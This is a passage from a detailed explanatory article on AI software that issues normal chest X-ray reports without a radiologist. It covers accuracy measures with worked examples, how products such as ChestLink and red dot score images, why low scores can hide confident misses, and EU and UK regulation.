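# Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays and the abnormalities it misses

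## What it means for software to report a chest X-ray alone

An autonomous normal report is a chest X-ray report of "no abnormality" that software issues as final, without a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) looking at the image. The software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports the X-ray as normal only if the score is below a set threshold. A human reads the rest, as before. At least one product, Oxipit's ChestLink, has European approval to work this way.

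A chest X-ray is a shadow picture. Air lets the rays through, so healthy lungs look dark, while bone, fluid and solid tissue absorb the rays and look pale. Someone reading it can see the lungs, the outline of the heart, the large blood vessels, the ribs and the diaphragm, and can spot pneumonia, fluid around a lung, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or a possible tumour. The image flattens the chest from front to back, so a rib or the heart can hide a small tumour. A CT scan shows much more because it builds cross-sections, but it costs more and gives a larger dose of radiation, so doctors usually start with an X-ray.

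A radiologist or, quite often in Britain, a radiographer with extra training writes the report. As *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025) points out, general practitioners (GPs) and other physicians often interpret the X-ray first, and an emergency doctor may treat the patient based on that reading. The formal report then confirms or corrects it and helps the referring doctor decide whether the patient needs antibiotics, a CT scan, a cancer referral or nothing. A good report also takes account of why the doctor requested the X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

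(British radiology has an older and confusingly similar word. An "autoreport", as the Royal College of Radiologists' *CQC Radiology review* explains, is a standard automatic reply telling the referring clinician to write a formal report or request one from the radiology department. No software reads anything. An auto-reported X-ray, in the AI sense, is one that the software reports as normal on its own, or would have reported in a study that only simulated its use.)

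Many chest X-rays are normal because doctors order them to rule something out. The proportion depends heavily on which patients are X-rayed. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), which is mainly about screening, cites studies that found disease in 1% to 20% of chest X-rays. Disease is more common among hospital patients. Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues collected 1,529 chest X-rays from emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients at four Danish hospitals, and expert readers classed only 429, or 28%, as normal, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

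### The workload argument

The argument for letting software report normal chest X-rays is mostly about staffing. Nash and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, that the gap will reach 40% by 2028, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software reported a large share of the normal X-rays, those patients would get their results sooner, and radiologists would have more time for X-rays with subtle or complicated disease.

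The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a shortfall of 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, and forecasts 40% by 2030.

The backlog figure is less reliable. It appears to come from a February 2015 survey of English hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR: Patients are waiting longer for imaging results*, a trade news report from the time, gives an estimate of 330,000 patients waiting over 30 days for an imaging report of any kind; the hospitals that responded had counted 257,158 late X-ray reports. A year later the estimate was down to 230,000, according to Cancer Research UK's *230,000 waiting more than a month for radiology test results in England* (2016). Many reports are still late. The 2025 census counts over a million imaging studies in 2024/25 that missed the 28-day reporting target. Nearly half a million were complex scans such as CT and MRI, and more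 than half a million were simpler ones. That is a year's total, while the 2015 figure was a queue on one date, so the two don't show a trend. But the typical chest X-ray is reported within days. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) gives a median of two days from test to report, with a quarter of reports out the same day.

It is also easy to overestimate how much radiologist time autonomous reporting would save. Nash and colleagues say that chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, but in England the share is nearer 17% (8.4 million of 49.9 million tests, on NHS England's figures). Plain X-rays are also quick to report. A complex CT scan may take far longer, according to the census, and complex scans are growing faster than the workforce, by 9% in a year against 4.3% for consultants. Removing a fifth of chest X-rays from the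 list would therefore free much less than a fifth of a radiologist's reporting time, and reporting fills only about half of a consultant's working week.

The volumes are still large enough to matter. Radiologists at the one hospital studied in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) reported 145,063 chest X-rays in twelve months, and a fifth of that is about 29,000 reports.

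### Marking findings, reordering the worklist, issuing the report

With most of the AI that hospitals now use on X-rays, a person still reads the image. Some of this software marks findings, for example by drawing a box around a suspected nodule. The radiologist then looks at the image, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. If the software marks nothing, the radiologist still reads the whole image.

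Other software reorders the worklist. Radiologists commonly read X-rays in order of arrival, and the software moves those that look urgent to the front. If it gives a low urgency score to an X-ray that shows disease, that X-ray ends up further back in the queue. The delay can do harm, but a radiologist still reads the X-ray.

Issuing the final report is different in kind, because for an auto-reported X-ray the software's output is the last step and no reader follows.

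The distinction matters for workload because software that leaves every X-ray with a reader has not saved much reading. In the 2025 census, 58% of UK radiology departments used AI to help interpret images and 26% used it to prioritise them. Among the departments using it for interpretation, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Among those using it to prioritise, 23% reported a reduction. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), a modelling study, also predicts a minimal effect from detection and triage tools and a stronger one from delegating whole examinations to software, which would leave no reader to catch its mistakes.

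A trial in which radiologists used software as a second reader measures their combined performance and gives little evidence of how the software would perform alone. Papers also use "triage" in different ways. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, it means putting urgent cases first, but in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, "autonomous triage" means sorting normal X-rays from abnormal ones without direct radiologist involvement. Anyone assessing a "triage" product should check whether a person still reads every X-ray.

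### A worked example with 1,000 X-rays

Suppose a hospital runs the software on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 are abnormal and 500 normal. The numbers are invented.

| | Auto-reported as normal | Kept for a radiologist | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Normal | 195 | 305 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The usual accuracy measures all come from this table.

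| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | abnormal X-rays kept ÷ all abnormal X-rays | 495 ÷ 500 = 99% |
| Specificity | normal X-rays auto-reported ÷ all normal X-rays | 195 ÷ 500 = 39% |
| Negative predictive value | normal X-rays auto-reported ÷ all auto-reported X-rays | 195 ÷ 200 = 97.5% |
| Auto-reported share | all auto-reported X-rays ÷ all X-rays | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |

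A specificity of 39% is fairly typical for this use, though it would be poor for most diagnostic tests. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. They argue that sensitivity should come first, and the table shows why. The 305 normal X-rays that the software keeps go to a radiologist, as they would have without it. They do warn that a flag on a normal X-ray may bias the radiologist towards finding something, and so lead to needless tests. The software reports the 5 abnormal X-rays in the other column as normal. Sensitivity can also overstate how much disease is found, because it counts an abnormal X-ray as a success once the software has kept it, even though the radiologist may still overlook the disease.

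How often does the software get it wrong? Five misses among the 1,000 X-rays that it processed is 0.5%. Five misses among the 200 that it auto-reported is 2.5%. Both are correct, and they differ by a factor of five because the software auto-reported one X-ray in five:

misses per auto-reported X-ray = misses per X-ray processed ÷ auto-reported share = 0.5% ÷ 20% = 2.5%

A hospital can use the rate of misses per X-ray processed to estimate how many misses to expect from a year's workload. A patient or GP with an autonomous normal report needs to know how likely that report is to be wrong, which is 100% minus the negative predictive value. The rate per X-ray processed can fall without any report becoming more trustworthy. Suppose the software processes 1,000 X-rays and auto-reports the 200 that score below the threshold, with 5 expected misses. If the hospital gave a random half of those 200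 to radiologists instead, the expected misses would fall to 2.5, or from 0.5% to 0.25% of the X-rays processed. But the software would then auto-report only 100 X-rays, so each autonomous normal report would still have a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

The Danish study shows how far apart the figures can get with real data. The software correctly auto-reported 120 normal X-rays. It also auto-reported ten that the expert readers had classed as abnormal: one with a critical finding and nine with findings too minor to need a mention, such as an extra rib at the base of the neck. That makes 130 auto-reported X-rays. (The press release's figure of 7.8% of all X-rays counts only the 120 correct ones; with the ten misses the auto-reported share is 8.5%.)

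| Danish study | Per X-ray processed (1,529) | Per X-ray auto-reported (130) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten misses | 0.65% | 7.7% |
| The critical miss only | 0.07% | 0.8% |

All four error rates describe the same software on the same X-rays, but the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. The rates differ partly because they use different denominators and partly because some count a harmless extra rib as an abnormality and others don't. Studies disagree on whether it should count. The rate in the bottom row is also very imprecise because it is based on a single critical miss.

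Negative predictive value has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how much disease there is to find. Write *p* for the share of X-rays that are abnormal. Then:

- misses per X-ray processed = *p* × (1 − sensitivity)
- auto-reported share = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity
- negative predictive value = (1 − *p*) × specificity ÷ auto-reported share

At a screening clinic where only 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the invented software, its sensitivity and specificity unchanged at 99% and 39%, would miss 1 abnormal X-ray and correctly auto-report 351 normal ones. Its negative predictive value would be 351 ÷ 352, or 99.7%. At the bottom of the screening range, where 1% of X-rays show disease, a program that picked X-rays at random and called them normal would average a negative predictive value of 99%. A negative predictive value therefore means little without the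 share of X-rays that are abnormal.

### Confident misses

Each of the five misses in the invented table is a confident miss, meaning an abnormal X-ray that scores below the threshold, so that the software auto-reports it as normal. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. A faint shadow that could be a nodule or two vessels crossing might score 0.4. The software's uncertainty does no harm in that case, because a radiologist would read the X-ray. Some products label every X-ray below the threshold "high-confidence normal". The label records where the score fell, and does not by itself give the probability that the X-ray is normal.

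Accuracy on difficult, borderline X-rays, which people tend to worry about with diagnostic software, has little bearing on the danger of missing disease that scores near zero. Software that is mediocre on borderline X-rays could be safe for autonomous use, but even excellent software is unsafe if it reliably scores some kind of disease near zero. The score is also not much help in finding the misses afterwards. Lowering the threshold would send some of them back to a radiologist, along with many normal X-rays, but the software would still report the misses that scored closest to zero as normal.

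The critical miss in the Danish study involved a 44-year-old man who came in with chest pain and breathlessness. The software classed his X-ray as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia. The hospital's radiologist had also reported the X-ray as normal, so a human reader would not have prevented the error. A fair account of the software's misses has to include how many of them radiologists would also have made.

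When software reports chest X-rays alone, the hospital loses a routine way of noticing missed abnormalities. Departments normally check quality by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, but an auto-reported X-ray has no radiologist's report to compare. If the software classifies an abnormal X-ray as normal with high confidence, the error comes to light if the patient returns, a later scan shows the disease, or someone deliberately rereads the X-ray. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software has already reported.

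## How the software arrives at a normal report

The software first checks that the image is of a kind it may handle. It then passes the image through one or more neural networks, reduces their output to a single abnormality score and compares that score with the threshold. This takes seconds. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) gives a mean of 7.1 seconds for red dot, a product of the British company Behold.ai, with which all five authors are affiliated.

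### From image file to filed report

X-ray machines save their images as DICOM files, the standard format in medicine. Each file holds the pixels and a header that lists details such as the patient's age and the direction of the view. ChestLink reads these files directly, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*. Software can often reject an unsuitable image from the header alone. SmartChest, a tool that alerts radiologists to two urgent findings, returns "NOT PROCESSED" if the image is a side view or the patient is outside its age range, according to a US device filing that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces.

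Poor image quality is harder to screen out because the software has to detect from the pixels whether the image shows the whole chest. Radiologists auditing red dot found nine X-rays that it had auto-reported even though their quality was too poor to call them normal. Three of these cut off the tops of the lungs.

The software then shrinks the image, which loses detail, and standardises its brightness. An IBM research prototype for finding normal X-rays used images of 128 × 128 pixels in 2019, and another used 512 × 512 in 2020. If the image covers 40 cm of the patient, each pixel is about 3 mm wide at the smaller size and 0.8 mm at the larger, so a 6 mm nodule would be about two pixels across at the smaller size and eight at the larger.

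The X-ray then goes through a neural network, usually a convolutional network, which applies many layers of small filters. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as the curve of the diaphragm. The last layer produces a number for each finding, and a final function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on labeled X-rays rather than writing the filters by hand. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the filters to bring the scores closer to the labels.

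The software combines the scores into one and applies the threshold. According to its entry on Beudamed, a website that copies the EU's register of medical devices, ChestLink generates a report only if it can confidently rule out "actionable radiological findings". The consultancy Hardian Health explains in *Autonomous Radiology AI* that the report goes straight into the hospital's image archive, where the referring doctor can read it.

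### Three documented designs

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. ChestLink can issue a normal report only for an adult who stood upright while the rays passed from back to front. Radiographers prefer this posteroanterior (PA) view, but for patients too ill to stand they usually take an anteroposterior (AP) view, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. ChestLink therefore leaves many of the sickest patients' X-rays to a radiologist, whatever they show. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, included both views in their study of red dot.

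Oxipit tuned ChestLink heavily for sensitivity. It also sells ChestEye, which detects 75 findings and marks them on the image for a radiologist. According to a news article, *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink runs ChestEye and writes a normal report if it detects none of the 75. That fits Sectra's current product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, in which the X-rays left for radiologists arrive with any of the 75 findings marked. But the article is second-hand, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues do not give the rule ChestLink uses to turn separate findings into one decision.

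Red dot is better documented. It is an ensemble of several networks that Behold.ai trained separately, and the software averages their scores. Some are DenseNet-121 networks, in which each layer receives the output of all the earlier layers in its block. The others are EfficientNet-B4 networks, from a family whose designers increased depth, width and image size together to get more accuracy from a given amount of computing. Different networks make somewhat different mistakes, so the average is usually more accurate than any one of them. However, low scores from most of the networks can outweigh a higher score from one that has detected real disease. Suppose eight of nine networks score a diseased X-ray at 0.01 and the ninth scores it at 0.28. The average is 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.05, the software would report the X-ray as normal.

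Behold.ai trained the networks on about 150,000 chest X-rays from the NHS and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists labelled them with 45 classes of abnormality. For a large part of the set, two radiologists labelled each X-ray independently and a third settled disagreements. On many images they also drew a box or outline around the abnormality. An X-ray with none of the 45 labels counted as normal, so if an X-ray showed some other disease and nobody removed it from the set, the networks would have been trained to classify that disease as normal.

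The NIH's own labels have the same weakness, but more severely. A program extracted them from written reports, and they cover only 14 findings. "No Finding" means only that none of those 14 was present, as Wong, Moradi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying disease-free chest X-ray images with deep transfer learning*. They needed radiologists to review 3,000 of the images and pick out 1,300 that were free of disease.

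The third design comes from a second Danish study by Plesner's group, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024). The study tested a commercial tool, outside its approved use, on the X-rays of 1,961 patients. Harrison.ai, which used to sell its radiology software as Annalise.ai, lists the study among its evidence. The tool scores 85 findings separately and had no overall abnormality score, so the vendor made one. The vendor rescaled the 85 scores to a common range and took the highest, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024).

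Developers can also train a network to give a single score for normal against abnormal, without identifying separate findings. Wong, Moradi and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Robust Network Architecture to Detect Normal Chest X-ray Radiographs*, using 112,828 training images. Most of their labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports. It counted an X-ray as normal if the report mentioned nothing from a long list of findings, the image was readable and any tubes were in the right place. "Normal" was therefore still defined by a list of findings, and if the radiologist had overlooked a tumour, the X-ray went into training as normal.

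### A worked example of the highest-score rule

The Danish tool rescales its scores because raw scores for different findings are not comparable. A network might rarely score even an obvious nodule above 0.2, yet often score an enlarged heart at 0.9. Without rescaling, the nodule score would hardly ever be the highest.

The table shows invented scores, already rescaled, for three X-rays and five findings. The threshold is 0.05.

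| Finding | Healthy chest | Fluid around a lung | Small tumour behind the heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodule or mass | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fluid around a lung | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces, as in pneumonia) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Highest score | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Result | Auto-reported | Kept for a radiologist | Auto-reported |

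The rule works well for the patient with fluid because one high score is enough to keep the X-ray, however low the other four are. Averaging the five scores would have given 0.25, even though one of them is 0.91.

The software missed the tumour with high confidence. The tumour raised the nodule score from the healthy chest's 0.02 to only 0.04, which was not enough to flag it. The heart's shadow may have covered most of the tumour, or shrinking the image may have blurred its edge. It may also have looked like the crossing blood vessels that appear unlabelled in thousands of training images. If the tumour had been a type of abnormality that the software doesn't score, the software could have avoided reporting the X-ray as normal only if the abnormality happened to raise the score for something else.

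It is tempting to read the highest score as the chance that the patient has something wrong. Even if every score were an accurate probability, that would be a mistake. Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the probabilities of the separate findings. Then:

highest *p* ≤ probability of at least one finding ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

For the X-ray with the tumour, the probability of at least one of the five findings would be between 4% and 11%. The bottom of that range is the highest of the five scores. The rule doesn't add low scores together, so five findings at 0.04 each count for no more than one finding at 0.04.

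A longer list of findings makes the rule more cautious, since an extra score can raise the maximum but never lower it. This helps to catch disease, but it also means that any one of the 85 scores can cause a false alarm on a healthy chest.

The Danish tool made errors of this kind. In one case, a 49-year-old woman had a recent, barely visible rib fracture, and her X-ray scored below all three thresholds for which RSNA gives results. The radiologist who reported the X-ray had also missed the fracture.

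### What the software does not receive

Red dot makes its prediction from pixels alone, without the referral, which might mention a fall or a fever. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* notes that radiologists know the patient's history, while an AI application uses only the image. The company gives this as one reason ChestLink reports only normal X-rays.

The software applies the same threshold to patients with very different risks, although a normal report is more likely to be wrong where disease is more common. If a smoker who is coughing up blood and a healthy visa applicant both have X-rays that score 0.03, they get the same report.

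The software's lack of context may also affect which diseases it misses. The Danish tool's errors were more serious on average than the radiologists', and Plesner thinks this is probably because radiologists take the clinical situation into account. The study did not test that explanation.

ChestLink also works without earlier X-rays, at least in the version used in the 2023 Danish study, according to an RSNA figure caption. Radiologists rely heavily on earlier X-rays because a small shadow that has not changed in ten years is probably a scar, while a new one of the same size could be cancer, and the two may look identical on a single image. If the shadow scores high, the lack of a comparison only takes up a radiologist's time. It is dangerous when a chest has changed slightly since last year but still looks normal.

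Many hospitals take a side view along with the frontal one. It shows the lung behind the heart, the spine, and the deep recess at the back of the chest where fluid first collects in a standing patient. ChestLink can analyse both views and did so in the Danish study, but in Oulu, Oxipit had not yet switched on the side-view analysis. Some findings in the Oulu study, such as changes in the vertebrae and fluid in that recess, were visible only from the side, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues classified these as insignificant. The two studies therefore tested the product on different inputs, and the Finnish one gives no evidence about how ChestLink handles disease that only a side view shows. Smith and colleagues excluded side views from the red dot study. A hospital that takes both views should find out whether an autonomous normal report covers both or only the frontal one.

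### Why a low score is not a measure of doubt

Oxipit writes that ChestLink has to be sure a patient is healthy "without any doubt". Red dot and the Danish tool do not measure doubt separately, although Behold.ai also calls its abnormality score a "confidence score". The score reflects how closely an image resembles the abnormal X-rays in the training set rather than the normal ones, so a diseased chest can get a very low score if it closely resembles the normal ones.

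A score of 0.04 does not necessarily mean a 4% chance of disease. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) notes that modern networks are often miscalibrated, which means that their scores do not match how often disease is present. Developers often worsen the mismatch by giving rare diseases extra weight in training, which shifts the scores. They can correct the scores afterwards, but a correction that stretches or squeezes the scale leaves the X-rays in the same order, so an abnormal X-ray that the software confidently scored as normal would still have one of the lowest scores.

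A separate measure of uncertainty could help catch these misses only if it picked out diseased X-rays among those that score below the threshold, without sending too many healthy ones back to radiologists.

The simplest candidate fails for a mathematical reason. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measured doubt as entropy, which for a score *p* is:

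*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.69 when the score is 0.5 and falls towards zero at either end. The invented tumour's score of 0.04 has an entropy of 0.17. The lowest entropy cut-off that Aperstein and colleagues used was 0.58, which sets aside scores between about 0.27 and 0.73. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because for scores below 0.5, entropy rises with the score, so ranking X-rays by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by score.

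Aperstein and colleagues found that wrong predictions tended to have high entropy. That is useful for software that must answer for every X-ray, but in autonomous reporting a radiologist reads the uncertain ones anyway. The researchers tested four findings in three collections of X-rays and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. Setting aside uncertain cases raised the AUC in eight of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in four. For consolidation in the NIH images, the AUC fell from 73% to 68% even though the method had set aside 43% of the cases.

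Disagreement within an ensemble is more promising, because it contains information that the average throws away. Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, built nine networks from DenseNet and EfficientNet designs, the two families in red dot, and split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average score
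- noise = average of the nine networks' own entropies
- disagreement = total uncertainty − noise

Here is that calculation for one finding, first for nine networks that agree and then for the nine invented networks from the red dot example.

| Scores | Average | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine at 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Eight at 0.01, one at 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.168 | 0.116 | 0.052 |

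Both X-rays have the same abnormality score and would be below the threshold. Another rule, which bars the software from reporting an X-ray when the networks disagree, would send the second one to a radiologist. The software would still report the first as normal because the networks agree on it. Networks trained on the same labels can miss the same abnormalities, and if all nine make the same error, this rule won't catch it.

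Laksara and Thayasivam's ensemble had an average calibration error of 0.073, which they consider excellent. This typical gap between the scores and the true frequency of disease is wider than the range from 0 to a threshold of 0.05. It is also an average over all predictions, so it is a poor guide to the few diseased X-rays with the lowest scores.

Other methods ignore the disease score and check whether the image itself is unusual. Some developers train such a detector only on disease-free scans. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) sets out the assumption behind this approach, that the model will fail to reconstruct diseased tissue accurately. In principle this could catch an abnormality that nobody put on a list, but the detector is a second normal-or-abnormal test with its own threshold and misses.

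These detectors can also have blind spots that depend on the network they check. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray, and then pasted small squares onto the test images. A detector that used the networks' internal features detected bright squares better than dark ones, by about 6% in AUC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector became better at detecting dark squares. On photographs of skin, they found similar gaps for most of 40 detectors, though the gap for ensembles was small. The size of the effect on real misses is unknown, because the study used pasted squares rather than signs of disease. The direction of the effect is still discouraging, because a second check would be most valuable for oddities that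 look nothing like what the network learned to find.

Detectors of unusual images may be more useful for catching technical problems, such as a new machine or a changed setting, though the common kind, which measures an image's distance from the training data, can miss subtle changes. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, instead grouped X-rays by their mix of fine and coarse detail, and found that a network's accuracy differed between groups by more than chance would explain. Accuracy was often worse on the X-rays with the most unusual mix, but for two findings in a Spanish collection it was better. A hospital could use this method as a warning that its images differ from those the network handles well, but it would be unlikely to pick out a small tumour behind the heart on an otherwise ordinary X-ray.

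## What regulators have approved and what the law permits

ChestLink's European certificate allows its maker to sell it as software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but whether a hospital may use it that way depends largely on national law. In the UK a person must still take responsibility for every report, and the United States appears to have authorised no comparable product. The best-documented live use is at a clinic in Lithuania, where radiologists still have to sign the reports.

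### The European certificate

ChestLink received its CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU laws that apply to it. The maker of a low-risk medical device can usually declare this alone, but for a riskier device, a notified body must first check the evidence. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay. The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in the United States.

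EU law sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in Class IIb, though it arguably belongs in Class III because a missed lung cancer can kill. The class affects what evidence the public can see, because EU law requires makers of Class III devices, but not of Class IIb software, to write a public summary of safety and clinical performance.

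For a Class IIb device, the notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews a technical file. The file includes a clinical evaluation, which sets out the manufacturer's evidence that the device performs as intended. The law sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum number of missed cancers. The manufacturer proposes how much evidence is enough, and the notified body accepts or rejects the case.

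According to Oxipit, ChestLink's approval certificate describes it as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". That phrase doesn't make clear that the software works without a radiologist. The EU device register is much clearer on this point, and it limits autonomous reports to X-rays with no "actionable radiological findings".

"No actionable findings" is a narrower claim than "normal". A healed rib fracture usually needs no action, so ChestLink could auto-report an X-ray that shows one and still be working as registered. The register description does not list which findings count as actionable, and a hospital should ask for that list before buying the product. Oxipit's publicity includes a broader claim than the register. In *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, a radiology manager describes patients getting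 "a clean bill of health" on the spot, which a chest X-ray cannot support, whether software or a radiologist reads it.

The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, in March 2026 and announced on 15 April that the purchase was complete. The price is not public, but part of it depends on commercial and regulatory milestones, according to Sectra's March announcement. Sectra therefore expects to seek further approvals, and its chief executive has said that he wants to bring the product to more markets. In a footnote to both announcements, Sectra explains that Class IIb certification confirms compliance with EU device rules and permits sale within the European Economic Area. This description is accurate, and it gives no assurance about how many diseased X-rays the software will miss.

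### The evidence Oxipit gave at the time

When Oxipit announced the certificate, it said ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in over a year of pilots. Its chief executive, Gediminas Peksys, said that a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot sites. During the pilots, ChestLink produced preliminary reports and people made the final ones.

It is hard to square 99% sensitivity with zero relevant errors. Oxipit's own estimate is that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care show no abnormality, which leaves at least 20% that do. On 500,000 X-rays:

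- abnormal X-rays = 500,000 × 20% = 100,000
- missed at 99% sensitivity = 100,000 × 1% = 1,000

Even at 99.9%, the sensitivity Oxipit quotes in later publicity, there would be about 100 misses. Radiologists may have reviewed every miss and judged the findings too minor to matter, nobody may have looked for misses systematically, or the 99% may have come from a smaller test set. The announcement doesn't show which is true, because it doesn't define "clinically relevant" or describe how anyone searched for errors.

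It also leaves out how many X-rays the software would have auto-reported, which determines how low an error rate the zero can support. If radiologists carefully reread *n* auto-reported X-rays and find no relevant error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. In 2021 Oxipit said that auto-reporting could cover up to 15% of a radiologist's daily work, which would be up to 75,000 of the 500,000. Finding no error in 75,000 would put the rate below about 1 in 25,000, but finding none in 1,000 would only put it below about 1 in 330. The radiologists would also have to reread the X-rays independently of the software, since they may look less carefully when confirming a draft report of "normal".

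The figure of 500,000 has referred to different things. In March 2021, a year before the certificate, Oxipit said it had validated the software on 500,000 X-rays from hospitals that used its products. In 2022, the figure was the number of X-rays ChestLink had processed in the pilots. In 2023, Oxipit's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* gave it as the size of the training set, "500K+". These may be three separate collections of similar size. If they overlap, Oxipit tested the software partly on its training images, which would inflate the results.

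Studies of ChestLink were published only after it got its CE certificate. Oxipit publicised the Finnish study, which was then a preprint, in a July 2022 press release, and the first Danish study appeared in March 2023. The notified body may have seen unpublished results, but outside readers had little more than the company's summary to go on when the certificate was issued. The case for the software is stronger now because of those studies, and the CE mark adds very little to it.

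A CE mark means that the manufacturer has committed itself to a stated purpose, an outside body has reviewed its evidence, and the manufacturer has a legal duty to keep monitoring the product on the market. A hospital still can't tell from the mark how often the software will miss disease in its own patients, on its own machines. Oxipit's recommended process for introducing ChestLink partly addresses this gap. The company first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The software then drafts reports during a supervised period, and both hospital and Oxipit staff check them before ChestLink is allowed to report alone. The first step mainly measures workload. Any local evidence about misses would have to come from the supervised period, and it would depend on how many drafts the staff checked and how carefully.

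### Why UK hospitals cannot use it unread

Behold.ai's red dot shows that a device's approval can be very different from permission to use it. Smith and colleagues' 2023 study described red dot as a UK Class IIa device that could issue an authorised report on a normal X-ray. British device rules at the time derived from older EU directives, which often put software in a lower class than the current EU regulation does, so red dot's lower class does not mean that anyone judged it safer than ChestLink.

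Whatever its class, a device that uses X-rays also comes under radiation law. In Britain this is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R. Every X-ray must have an identified referrer who requests it, a practitioner who decides that the exposure is justified, and an operator who carries out practical tasks. Someone must also record a clinical evaluation of the image. Nash and colleagues conclude that a human operator must be the final signatory, so autonomous reporting is "currently legally prohibited in the UK". They add that a clinical evaluation covers what the image means for the patient as well as how it looks, and software without access to the referral may be unable to assess what the image means for the patient.

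They are clinicians interpreting the law, but the regulator takes the same position. The Care Quality Commission's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, in the version online in August 2026, allows only qualified and trained human operators to be responsible for clinical evaluation. AI may support human decisions but cannot legally replace them. The Commission enforces the regulations in England, so a hospital there would take a considerable risk by relying on a different reading.

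A radiologist could not satisfy the guidance by signing the software's normal reports in batches without opening the images, because the software would still be making the decision. If the radiologist does open each image, the report is no longer autonomous.

Vendors have nevertheless offered the option to British hospitals. In its 2023 article, Oxipit told NHS customers that it could configure each installation "according to local preference in terms of autonomy". The EU device register lists the UK among the 32 countries where ChestLink is available. A hospital can therefore lawfully buy an autonomous product but have no lawful way to use it autonomously. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) in Sussex is more typical of current NHS use. In August 2026 it introduced Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software as a decision-support tool that helps prioritise X-rays for a human reader.

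### Changes to the UK rules since April 2026

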